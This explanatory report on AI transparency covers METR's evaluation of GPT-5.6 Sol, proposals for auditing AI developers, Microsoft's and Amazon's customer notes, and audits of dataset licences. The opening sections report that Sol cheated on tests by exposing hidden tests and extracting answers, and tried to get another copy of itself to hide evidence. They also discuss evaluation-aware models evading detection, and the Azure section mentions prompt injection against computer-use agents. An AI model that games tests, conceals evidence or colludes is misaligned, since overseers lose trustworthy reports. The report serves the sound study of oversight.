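METR measures autonomy with a "50 per cent time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure describes human working time, not how long the model runs.

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts.

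| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have been able to solve the task honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several informative long tasks have no data left |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | The model gets credit for work it didn't do |

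A small example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so tasks of this length are beyond the horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and within it under the third.

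The two higher estimates are also extrapolations. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the data put almost no upper limit on the estimate.

The seven steps help clarify what METR established. The version is clear, because METR tested both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" one. The elicitation is less settled, because METR believes its prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats. The baselines apply only to the lowest of Sol's three figures, 11.3 hours, which Transformer puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR had earlier estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The known leak of answers was in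 the test environment, not the training data, but it distorts a score in much the same way as a training data leak.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, because a model with a true horizon of 270 hours would probably have stood out on other tests too. But it is an expert judgement that rests partly on the developer's own data and very little on the time horizon.

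OpenAI's system cards instead assess autonomy through a rating for AI self-improvement. The card for Astra, Sol's successor, rates that model below High, partly because of its results on real bugs from OpenAI's research. If that rating is right, Sol is presumably below High as well. This is a stronger claim than METR's, which rules out only Critical, the level above High. It is also narrower in scope than a time horizon, which covers software tasks in general. The 11.3-hour figure therefore doesn't test OpenAI's rating and can't independently confirm it.

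METR also drew some reassurance from Sol's bad behaviour. The cheating was fairly overt, and OpenAI had found and shared other incidents, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence, so METR thought OpenAI would probably detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR might worry *more* about a future model that visibly misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

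Astra fits that description in some respects. In OpenAI's tests it misbehaved much less than Sol, often suspected that it was being tested, and revealed less in its working notes. None of this shows that Astra conceals anything, but if both more and less misbehaviour can indicate a problem, test scores alone can't show whether it does. METR believes that nobody can distinguish better behaviour from better evasion through ordinary pre-release testing, and that doing so takes deep access to a developer's internal systems.

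### Who checks the developer

Outsiders can check a developer in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they get to see.

| Form of checking | What the outsiders do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited pre-release testing | Run their own tests on the model shortly before launch | Little time, on terms the developer sets |
| Review of a risk report | Read the developer's full safety argument and judge whether the evidence supports it | The developer selects the evidence |
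| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company for longer, with sight of its monitoring, incidents and decisions | They may grow close to the staff they are checking, and need the company's goodwill to stay |
| Full audit | Check the company's claims and practices against set standards, using records, systems and interviews | Costly, and few organisations have the expertise |

These forms can overlap. For Sol, METR ran tests and also received the model's unedited chain of thought, information about incidents inside OpenAI, and updated answers to a questionnaire on the main claims in a risk report. This gave it much more evidence than Apollo Research had in its three days with Astra.

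In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for full audits. They argue that publication alone can't create enough trust, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor would see those details and publish a conclusion, as an accountant does with a company's books. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal-only models and how it makes safety decisions, all of which a test of one released model could miss.

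Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for every frontier developer, and they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller examination of the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

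METR's work on Sol probably belongs at AAL-1 on this scale, because it dealt mainly with one model and relied on OpenAI for some of the decisive evidence. The scale helps readers because "independently evaluated" could otherwise mean anything from an afternoon with the public chatbot to months inside the company.

Giving auditors deep access risks leaking the developer's methods or weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and security testers already work on similar terms.

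Payment is harder to solve. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset it, and developers who can choose their auditor have an incentive to pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and a non-profit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards, much as one already does for financial auditors in the United States. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Illinois now requires independent audits, but such a law doesn't remove the conflict if the company still picks and pays the auditor.

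Several contributors to the proposal also have an interest in its adoption, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain influence or business if audits became routine. This is a reason to want the quality controls they propose in place before demand for audits grows, but not a reason to dismiss their argument.

Publication rights matter as much as money. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.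 It had published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of agreement.

A developer can fairly ask to remove trade secrets and correct factual errors before an evaluation is published. It doesn't need a veto over the findings. Even an unused veto does harm, because readers can't know whether they are seeing every evaluation or only the ones the developer accepted. A useful card would state how long the evaluators had, which model versions they used, who paid them, and what the developer could remove.

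### Redactions

A system card should leave out information that would endanger the public, such as a detailed protocol for enhancing a pathogen or a working method for getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the names of the software Astra had broken into, because the makers were still fixing the flaws. Once the flaws are fixed, OpenAI should publish the names.

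McCaslin and colleagues show that developers usually need to withhold very little from a system card. In their invented sample question, they black out the pathogen and the characteristic to be enhanced but leave the structure of the task, so readers can still judge its difficulty. They also describe the length and subject of the passages removed from the answer. Developers have another reason to keep questions private, which is that a model could learn them from the web, but publishing one example out of 33 would reveal little.

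When a developer can't publish a detail, STREAM allows it to share the material with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the card. For example, the statement might confirm that the testers tried hard enough to get past the model's refusals. Such a statement is much better than the developer's own assurance, provided the outside body saw the specific material and had time to study it.

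Commercial secrecy deserves less deference. A developer might reasonably protect an unusual training method or the details of its agent software, but it's hard to see what an attacker or competitor could do with the number of questions in a test, the number of runs, the date of the checkpoint or the width of a confidence interval. If those are missing, the likelier explanations are haste, habit or an unflattering result. A marked redaction is more useful to readers than an unmarked omission because it at least shows them where to direct a question.

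### When a card no longer matches the product

A card describes one version of a model on one date, while the product around it keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or its software and people find new uses for it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Some things, such as a company's management, need only periodic review. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a new review, and software can monitor continuously for smaller changes.

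The most direct way to check whether a system card is current is to compare the model version it covers with the identifier that the product or API reports. If the identifier has changed and the card hasn't, the card's results describe an older model. A family name isn't specific enough for this comparison. Ghosh and colleagues found sources using "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" for what might be the same model, and only one of these names includes a date.

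Even if the model identifier hasn't changed, the developer may have added a tool, loosened a filter, or changed the model's default reasoning time, any of which could alter a result. Release notes often mention such changes when the card doesn't. The product may also pass some requests to another model. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, so a customer with such a task needs the older model's card as well.

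Corrections are easier to spot if the developer keeps a change log, as OpenAI did when it revised Astra's health results. If a card has neither a log nor a revision date, readers can't tell whether its figures have changed. Ghosh and colleagues included a field in their form for whether a model or benchmark is still current or has been replaced, but it was empty for every entry. Until developers supply that information, a bank that relies on a card should save a dated copy with the model's identifier, and repeat its own most important tests whenever the identifier or the safeguards change.

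## Writing and using a transparency note

A system card can help the bank decide whether to trust a model, but it gives little advice on building a chatbot around that model. The company that runs the service, in this case Microsoft, gives that advice in a transparency note. Microsoft had published 40 of these notes by 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*.

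Application and platform cards have begun to replace transparency notes and serve much the same purpose. Microsoft introduces its platform card for Discovery, a service for scientific research, in nearly the same words as the notes, but with "application owners" in place of "system owners".

### Inside the Azure OpenAI note

The bank would start with the note for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. In the April 2026 version for text models, Microsoft first explains that the models write by repeatedly predicting the next word. A table lists 17 groups of models and whether each handles text, images or sound.

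Microsoft then defines ten key terms. The most useful for the bank is "ungrounded content", which means output that is inaccurate compared with the source material. If the bank's fee list is out of date, the chatbot can quote an old fee and its answer will still be grounded.

The part on capabilities explains how customers can steer a model without retraining it, by putting instructions and typically zero to 100 examples in the prompt. Microsoft also describes a tool that scores a model's answers on nine kinds of test, such as whether an answer agrees with an expert's or contains a required phrase.

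The models will discuss almost anything in ChatGPT, but the intended uses are much narrower. A chatbot should answer limited questions from trusted documents, and a summarising tool should cover only topics that the customer has built into it.

Microsoft's strongest warnings are in its considerations for choosing a use. It describes the service as unsuitable for open-ended writing on any topic. It also calls the service unsuitable where up-to-date facts are crucial, unless people review the answers, or the model searches the customer's own documents and the customer has verified that this works. It advises customers to avoid uses that could seriously injure someone or affect their legal status or access to credit, work, housing, healthcare or welfare benefits. Microsoft adds that meaningful human review can reduce the risk of harm, but doesn't make clear whether review makes such a use acceptable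 or only less dangerous.

The limitations include biased, offensive and false output. For example, many translation systems turn "He is a nurse" into "She is a nurse" when they translate it to and from Turkish, which has no separate words for "he" and "she". Microsoft also warns that a model may misrepresent a trusted document it draws on, so giving the chatbot a correct fee list doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

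In the section on performance, Microsoft gives no accuracy figure and defines good performance as doing what the customer and its users expect, without harmful output, because two people can disagree about how useful the same answer is. This is reasonable for a service with so many uses, but it means every customer has to write its own standard.

The advice on evaluation is short and refers customers to Microsoft's companion guide, *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*. The guide has four stages: identifying possible harms, measuring their frequency and severity, reducing them, and planning how to run the system. Customers can reduce harm through their choice of model, the platform's filters, the design of the application, and what they tell its users.

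### Who controls what

Microsoft fixes a few safeguards for everyone and leaves most other choices to the customer.

| Choice | Who makes it | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on biosecurity content and the model's raw reasoning | Microsoft | Protection against serious misuse | Customers can't inspect the full reasoning behind an answer |
| Safety checks on fine-tuned models | Microsoft | A check for harmful training data and output | Customers can't adapt the thresholds to their field |
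| Strictness of content filters | Customer, within Microsoft's limits | Fewer harmful answers | More harmless messages blocked |
| Source documents and search settings | Customer | Fewer invented answers | More questions left unanswered |
| Limits on length and frequency of use | Customer | Less misuse and less drift off the topic | Less room to explain complicated rules |
| Fine-tuning | Customer | A consistent format or tone, with shorter prompts | A narrower model that may repeat its training data |
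| A reasoning model | Customer | Better results on complex problems | Slower answers |
| Human review | Customer | A chance to catch errors before they do harm | Staff time and delay |

Microsoft explains the drawbacks of fine-tuning and reasoning models. For search settings and length limits, it mostly describes the benefits, so customers have to work out the drawbacks themselves.

The content filters sort material into four levels of severity. Microsoft automatically blocks the highest level and often blocks the medium level, while low-severity content may only get a flag. A stricter setting will stop more abuse, but it may also stop a customer from describing abuse that happened to them. According to Microsoft's training module *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*, anyone who wants to modify the filters must complete an extra registration, although that rule dates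 from 2024 and may have changed. A setting that suited an older model may not suit its successor, because newer models are more likely to give a toned-down answer to a sensitive request than to refuse it.

Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 carries an "elevated risk", compared with previous versions, of producing explicit content, and of producing harmful content when it summarises. It advises customers to evaluate their filter settings before launch and monitor the model afterwards. This is more useful than a general warning about offensive output because it covers a particular model and task and includes steps customers can take. But Microsoft gives no rates, so customers can't tell how large the risk is or how much it has risen.

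Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples. Microsoft recommends it for style, format and specific skills, but advises against relying on it alone to add new knowledge or where the facts change often. A model trained on narrow data can lose some of its general ability. It may also repeat its training examples word for word, including any personal details the customer forgot to remove. Microsoft checks fine-tuned models against fixed thresholds, whatever filter settings the customer has chosen for the application.

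The computer-use model takes in screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard commands. Microsoft suggests it for filling in and submitting web forms, but tells customers to avoid using it for irreversible or highly consequential actions, such as deleting files or making payments. It warns that the model may sometimes act without explicit authorisation. Web pages on the screen also expose the model to prompt injection. For these reasons, Microsoft recommends running it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the customer's own) with no access to sensitive data. It's hard to follow all of this advice at once, because submitting a form is often irreversible and many forms consist mostly of sensitive data.

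### A chatbot for benefits advice

Suppose a county agency that pays housing and disability benefits wants a chatbot for its website. In the agency's first plan, the chatbot would answer any question about benefits in English or Spanish, estimate whether the user qualifies, and fill in the application.

Microsoft advises customers to avoid consequential uses in areas that include social welfare benefits, so the agency narrows the plan. The chatbot will explain published rules, list the documents an applicant needs and describe how to appeal. It won't estimate whether anyone qualifies, and caseworkers will still decide every claim. The chatbot will also link to the application form instead of filling it in, because a benefits application contains the kind of information that Microsoft wants kept from the computer-use model.

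To ground the answers, the agency loads its current rules and payment rates and tells the model to use nothing else. It decides against fine-tuning the model on caseworkers' old emails because payment rates change every year and the emails are full of names and medical details. Instead, it adjusts how strictly the service selects passages, how many documents it retrieves, and whether answers must stay within them. Strict settings will leave more people without an answer, so the service gives them a caseworker's phone number. One employee is responsible for replacing the relevant document on the day a rule changes.

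Human review needs more thought than Microsoft's advice suggests. If caseworkers review only decisions on claims, they will never hear from a woman who doesn't apply because the chatbot wrongly implied that her savings were too high. They could check every answer before it went out, but then the chatbot would save little time. The agency decides that answers suggesting a person can't get a benefit will need staff approval, and the rest will go out immediately. The software that flags these answers will miss some, so staff also read a random sample of answers every week.

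The agency wants the chatbot to summarise each conversation for the caseworker who takes over. Claimants may describe violence or injury, so if the agency uses GPT-5.4, it has to take the warning about summaries seriously. It can test the summaries on such conversations, choose a different model, or pass on the full conversation instead.

Next comes the local test. The companion guide by Microsoft advises customers to write inputs that are likely to cause each harm, define what counts as a failure, and score the results by hand before automating anything. The agency lists four failures:

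- telling an eligible person that they don't qualify
- inventing a deadline or a required document
- giving worse answers in Spanish than in English
- blocking a message from someone who describes violence or thoughts of suicide

Staff collect 300 questions from past enquiries, 150 in each language, remove the personal details and write correct answers. They add a separate set of distressing messages to test for the fourth failure. The test uses the same instructions, documents and filters as the chatbot will have at launch, and two caseworkers grade every answer. Microsoft's evaluation tool can do some of this work, such as checking that each answer about appeals includes the helpline number. It doesn't measure harmful content, so staff need another method for that.

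Even if none of the 300 answers wrongly turns an eligible person away, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate extends to 1.2 per cent. At 20,000 questions a month, that rate would mean about 240 failures. For Spanish alone, with 150 questions, the interval extends to 2.4 per cent. The agency should therefore launch in stages, as Microsoft recommends, first with staff and then with a small share of claimants. It also needs a button for reporting inaccurate answers and a quick way to switch the chatbot off.

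The agency then writes a short note of its own. Microsoft advises customers to explain their system's abilities and limits, and to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. A page for claimants could state which benefits the chatbot covers, when the agency last updated the rules, that an answer is not a decision, and how to reach a person.

Microsoft's note leaves the agency with several questions:

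- How often does the model get benefits questions wrong?
- How much worse is its Spanish than its English?
- How many genuine messages will the filters block at each setting?
- Does the law allow the agency to use a chatbot in this way?

The local test can give rough answers to the first three questions. The fourth is for the agency's lawyers, because Microsoft leaves customers to evaluate their own legal duties.

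The agency should also ask somebody outside the project to review the design. Microsoft does this internally for work that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. In the year to June 2026 the company handled more than 450 of these cases, and nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for customers. A benefits chatbot that Microsoft built for the agency would probably get such a review, but an agency that builds its own has to arrange one.

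### Where the note falls short

The main weakness of the Azure OpenAI note is that the text-model version contains no measured results. Microsoft warns that languages other than English "will experience worse performance", but doesn't say how much worse or in which languages. It does have some evidence, since it states in the note on its safety-testing tools that it has evaluated the models Azure sells directly. Publishing even a few of those results, with the filter settings used, would give customers a starting point for their own tests.

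Microsoft's transparency note repeatedly refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for detail, including the cards for o1 and GPT-5. This avoids repetition, and OpenAI knows more about its models than Microsoft does. But the results in OpenAI's cards may not hold when the models run with Microsoft's filters. The note also warns about GPT-5.4 but names no system card for it.

Because the note covers so many models, it is hard to tell which advice applies to which model. For instance, Microsoft warns that the service has no information about events after its training date, yet the deep research models in the same note search the web. A customer has to read the whole note and work out which general warnings do not apply to its chosen model.

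Some passages were also out of date by April 2026. Microsoft described GPT-3's training data in some detail, and stated that a filtered version of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, made up 60 per cent of the weighted mix. For GPT-4 it mentioned only public data and data that OpenAI had licensed. It gave no description for the GPT-5 series, although a new customer was far more likely to use GPT-5 than GPT-3. The table of models still included GPT-4.5, whose preview version Microsoft had retired in July 2025.

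The computer-use warnings are more seriously out of date because they refer only to the older preview model. Moneypenny's *Introducing GPT-5.4 in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of 5 March, describes computer use as built into GPT-5.4. A customer could conclude that the advice about virtual machines and sensitive data doesn't cover the newer model, though the same dangers presumably apply.

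A better note would have a separate page for each model that customers can still buy, with a date, a link to the matching system card and results from tests run with the provider's default filters on. General advice about choosing a use could stay on a shared page, since it changes more slowly.

Nobody seems to have published a study of what customers do with transparency notes. Microsoft supported research at the University of California, Berkeley, that informed a playbook on transparency in generative AI, and the company is also examining what information people need, who needs it and when. It says it introduced its new card templates partly because customers were interested in concrete guidance. This suggests that some customers want more practical advice, but it doesn't show whether they followed the advice they already had.

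### Amazon's AI Service Cards

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), publishes AI Service Cards for the same kind of reader. AWS (2024) describes them as a single place to find a service's intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on getting good results. The main difference from Microsoft's note is that a card usually covers one model or a small family. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), for example, applies to the release of that model current on 2 December 2025. AWS's card for another model, *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025), is also dated.

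The Nova 2 Lite card also reports that the model responded safely to more than 98 per cent of 6,400 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and to 95.8 per cent of 1,400 prompts designed to draw out biased ones. The second figure means about 59 failures. These results are better than none, but outsiders can't judge how hard the prompts were because AWS used its own private set. The card doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests. It explains how AWS calculates a score for robustness to small changes in wording but doesn't give the score.

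AWS is more precise than Microsoft about languages. Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages, but AWS intends its safeguards for only 15. The benefits agency could see at once that the list includes Spanish but not Vietnamese. The card also includes a complete example, in which a shop turns a list of features into a catalogue entry for rubbish bags. The example covers the people involved and the errors that would matter. It is a helpful model for anyone writing a note, although a higher-stakes example would have taught customers more about human review.

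Amazon divides responsibility much as Microsoft does. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announces that approved customers of two earlier Nova models can adjust settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but not the controls that protect children and privacy. Customers also pay for Nova 2 Lite's reasoning but can't see it.

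Amazon can be more specific partly because it made both the model and the service, while Microsoft describes models that OpenAI trained. AWS also promises to tell customers about new versions of Nova 2 Lite and give them time to switch. Customers are still responsible for testing their whole application on data that represent its real use, so the agency would need to run its 300 questions on Amazon's service too.

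## Tracing where a dataset came from

The benefits agency can ask its chatbot 300 questions, but the answers won't show where the model's training data came from or whether anyone had permission to use it. To find out, someone has to trace the data from the file a developer downloaded back to the people who wrote it or the software that generated it. Auditors mostly do this for public datasets.

Much of the work concerns licences, in which the owner of a dataset sets out what others may do with it. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows almost any use as long as users keep the licence text and copyright notice. A non-commercial licence rules out business use. A share-alike licence requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to license it on the same terms.

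### How an audit works

1. Fix the version. The auditor notes the dataset's name, version number and download date, and keeps a hash of the file. Makers can add material or change a licence later, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.
2. List the components. A popular collection may combine hundreds of smaller datasets.
3. Follow each component to its original source, through hosting pages, code repositories and papers. The trail should end with whoever wrote, recorded or generated the material, not whoever uploaded it last.
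4. Record who made each component and how. People may have written it for the purpose, a program may have scraped it from websites, or a model may have generated it. If a model did, the auditor needs its name, because the provider's terms may restrict what people do with the output.
5. Read the licence at the source. It has to come from the makers of the data and cover the data, since many projects keep data and code together and license only the code. For scraped material, the auditor also reads the website's terms.
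6. Compare that licence with the one on the hosting site.
7. Record what remains uncertain. "No licence found" is a different result from "free to use", and if two pages state different licences, the record should include both.

### The first large audit

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, used much the same method on 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections. Experts chose the collections because developers widely used them to fine-tune language models. The collections ranged in size from one dataset to 467.

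Annotators gathered every licence stated for a dataset in its paper, in the collection, or on GitHub, Hugging Face or Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to their code and data). They kept only licences that the dataset's makers had applied to the data itself, and accepted a Hugging Face label only if the makers had uploaded it. With help from legal experts, they then recorded whether each licence limited use to non-commercial or academic purposes, required credit, or required share-alike terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

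| Hosting site | No licence stated | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit | Commercial labels the audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 349 of 519 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 176 of 462 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 313 of 351 |

By going back to the sources, the annotators reduced the share of datasets without a licence to 31 per cent.

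The last column matters most to a company looking for data. On Hugging Face, 462 datasets had a label that allowed commercial use, but the audit confirmed only 176 of those labels. Another 122 datasets were for non-commercial or academic use only, and the annotators found no licence from the makers for the other 164. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

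The headline error rates need careful interpretation. Mahari and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the Hugging Face entries fell into a different category from the one they assigned, but in about three-quarters of those mismatches the entry was blank rather than wrongly labeled. The "more permissive" column also counts a blank as an error if the source had a restriction.

Auditors disagree about datasets with no licence at the source. Mahari and colleagues argue that the creators of these datasets imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing licence as a warning, because the owner keeps full copyright by default. The second reading is safer, since a developer with no licence has no evidence that the owner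 agreed.

On average, each restricted dataset covered 3.4 tasks and drew on 4.2 sources, compared with 1.7 tasks and 1.6 sources for a commercially usable one. Restricted datasets also included more creative writing, more reasoning and much longer answers. Commercially usable datasets covered short tasks such as classification and translation better, as well as code, where makers can easily filter for permissive licences. The share of datasets that were restricted rose from an average of 20 per cent in earlier years to 61 per cent in 2023.

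Synthetic data explains much of this gap. Models had generated about 45 per cent of the restricted datasets but only 13 per cent of the commercially usable ones. OpenAI's terms at the time forbade customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Mahari and colleagues counted those terms as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that this classification is disputable, because the terms are a contract and someone who only downloads a dataset never agreed to them. About 12 per cent of all the datasets contained OpenAI output and 23 per cent were restricted, so the status of up to half the restricted datasets could depend on how a court reads that contract.

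### The terms behind the licence

A dataset can have a clear licence and still contain material that came with other conditions. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit for the Initiative, covered 3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video datasets. It compared each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources, such as a video site's rules or the terms of the model that generated the text.

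| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content under such a licence, by tokens or hours | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a restricted source, by tokens or hours | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

The bottom row covers content with a restriction on at least one of its sources, so a huge collection may count in full because of one small batch of restricted text. This doesn't mean that almost all public training data is off limits, but a developer who reads only the dataset's licence will usually miss a condition attached to an earlier source.

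The restrictions on text often came from OpenAI and other model providers, while those on speech and video often came from websites and social media. YouTube supplied nearly a million hours each of speech and video, and no other source reached 100,000. Model providers' terms are becoming more important because synthetic text grew from less than 0.1 per cent of the volume of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10 per cent in 2024.

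Tracing creators also showed that the data came from few places. Organisations in North America and Europe made 93 per cent of the text, while those in Africa and South America made less than 0.2 per cent of any kind of content.

### What websites allow

Most of the text in the largest training sets comes from web pages whose owners never licensed them for AI. Website owners can state their wishes in two places. The first is robots.txt, a small file with instructions for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. An owner can use the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site. The major search engines follow such requests, but the file isn't legally enforceable and can't physically stop a crawler. The second is the terms of service, a contract in ordinary language between the site's owner and its users. The owner may be able to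 enforce these terms in court, but most crawlers ignore them.

A site's robots.txt file can conflict with its terms of service because robots.txt controls who may visit, while the terms can control what visitors do with the content. Suppose a recipe site's terms allow academic research but forbid commercial AI training. Common Crawl supplies its copies of web pages to both academics and companies, so the site must either block it and shut out researchers whom the terms allow, or admit it and let companies get the recipes too.

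*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover monthly copies of both documents from January 2016 to April 2024.

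In mid-2023, sites that supplied about 1 per cent of the tokens fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the figure was 5 to 7 per cent across the three training sets, and 20 to 33 per cent among the largest domains. Terms of service restricted 45 to 55 per cent of all tokens.

These figures describe what a developer could collect again in 2024 if it respected every restriction. They don't show that the original collectors ignored anyone's wishes. The pages in C4 date from April 2019, years before terms of service commonly mentioned generative AI. An auditor should therefore record a site's permissions both on the date of collection and at the time of the audit. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether a site with no restrictions had consented.

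The robots.txt figures also overstate the restrictions on any one developer, because a site counts if it blocks any of several organisations. Among C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9 per cent of the tokens blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Some of these differences were probably accidental, since a site has to list every crawler by name. About 4.5 per cent of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, but did not block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

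Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 per cent of all tokens by April 2025. Later measurements can't test this because they count websites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the top million websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.1 per cent blocked ClaudeBot. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2 per cent blocked GPTBot. The paper lists Claude-Web as one of Anthropic's crawlers, so even specialists disagree about which names a site should block.

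News sites block crawlers especially often. In May 2025, 60 per cent of 3,369 reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of 710 misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). A developer that respects robots.txt may therefore collect a less reliable mix of news, although the paper makes no claim about the effect on models.

A more recent difficulty is that one crawler may serve several purposes, so a site that blocks it to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, reports that these mixed-use bots make more than a third of classified crawler requests. It also cites evidence from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, that the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked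 its declared one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a blocked site wasn't crawled or that the owner of an unblocked site consented.

### Conditions lost on the way to a product

Licence conditions can also disappear after someone trains a model. Jewitt and colleagues followed declared licences along 232,270 chains from datasets to models on Hugging Face and then to applications on GitHub. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. Where every link had one, permissive licences lasted from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time, while every type of licence with stronger conditions lasted less than 7 per cent of the time.

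One example is the language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is labelled Apache 2.0 and used by 1,656 of the applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence, and three have share-alike terms that are missing from the model's label.

Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", a term that implies a dataset's conditions should pass to any model trained on it. Whether they should is an open legal question, so a missing condition doesn't prove that anyone broke a licence, but it leaves the next developer without warning. The sample is also limited, because only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and their developers may be more or less careful than others.

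Clarifying the rights to a few old datasets could partly fix the problem, and would help more than doing the same for thousands of small ones. In the chains where a licensed model came from an unlicensed dataset, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, alone reaches 1,709 applications.

Two earlier papers from the same group had similar findings. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5 per cent of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines artefacts with permissive labels. Only 2.3 per cent of those datasets included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of applications. Unlike dataset makers, software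 developers have had decades of practice and tools for this.

### One label, three sources

Suppose a volunteer uploads HelpDesk, a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 customer-service questions and answers, and labels it "Apache 2.0". The company building the bank's chatbot wants to fine-tune a model on it. An auditor finds that the dataset has three components.

| Component | Condition at the source | After the merger |
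|---|---|---|
| 40,000 examples that a software firm wrote | Apache 2.0 | Users must still keep the licence and notices, and mark changes |
| 25,000 dialogues that a university recorded for training chatbots | Creative Commons licence requiring credit and forbidding commercial use | Both conditions still apply |
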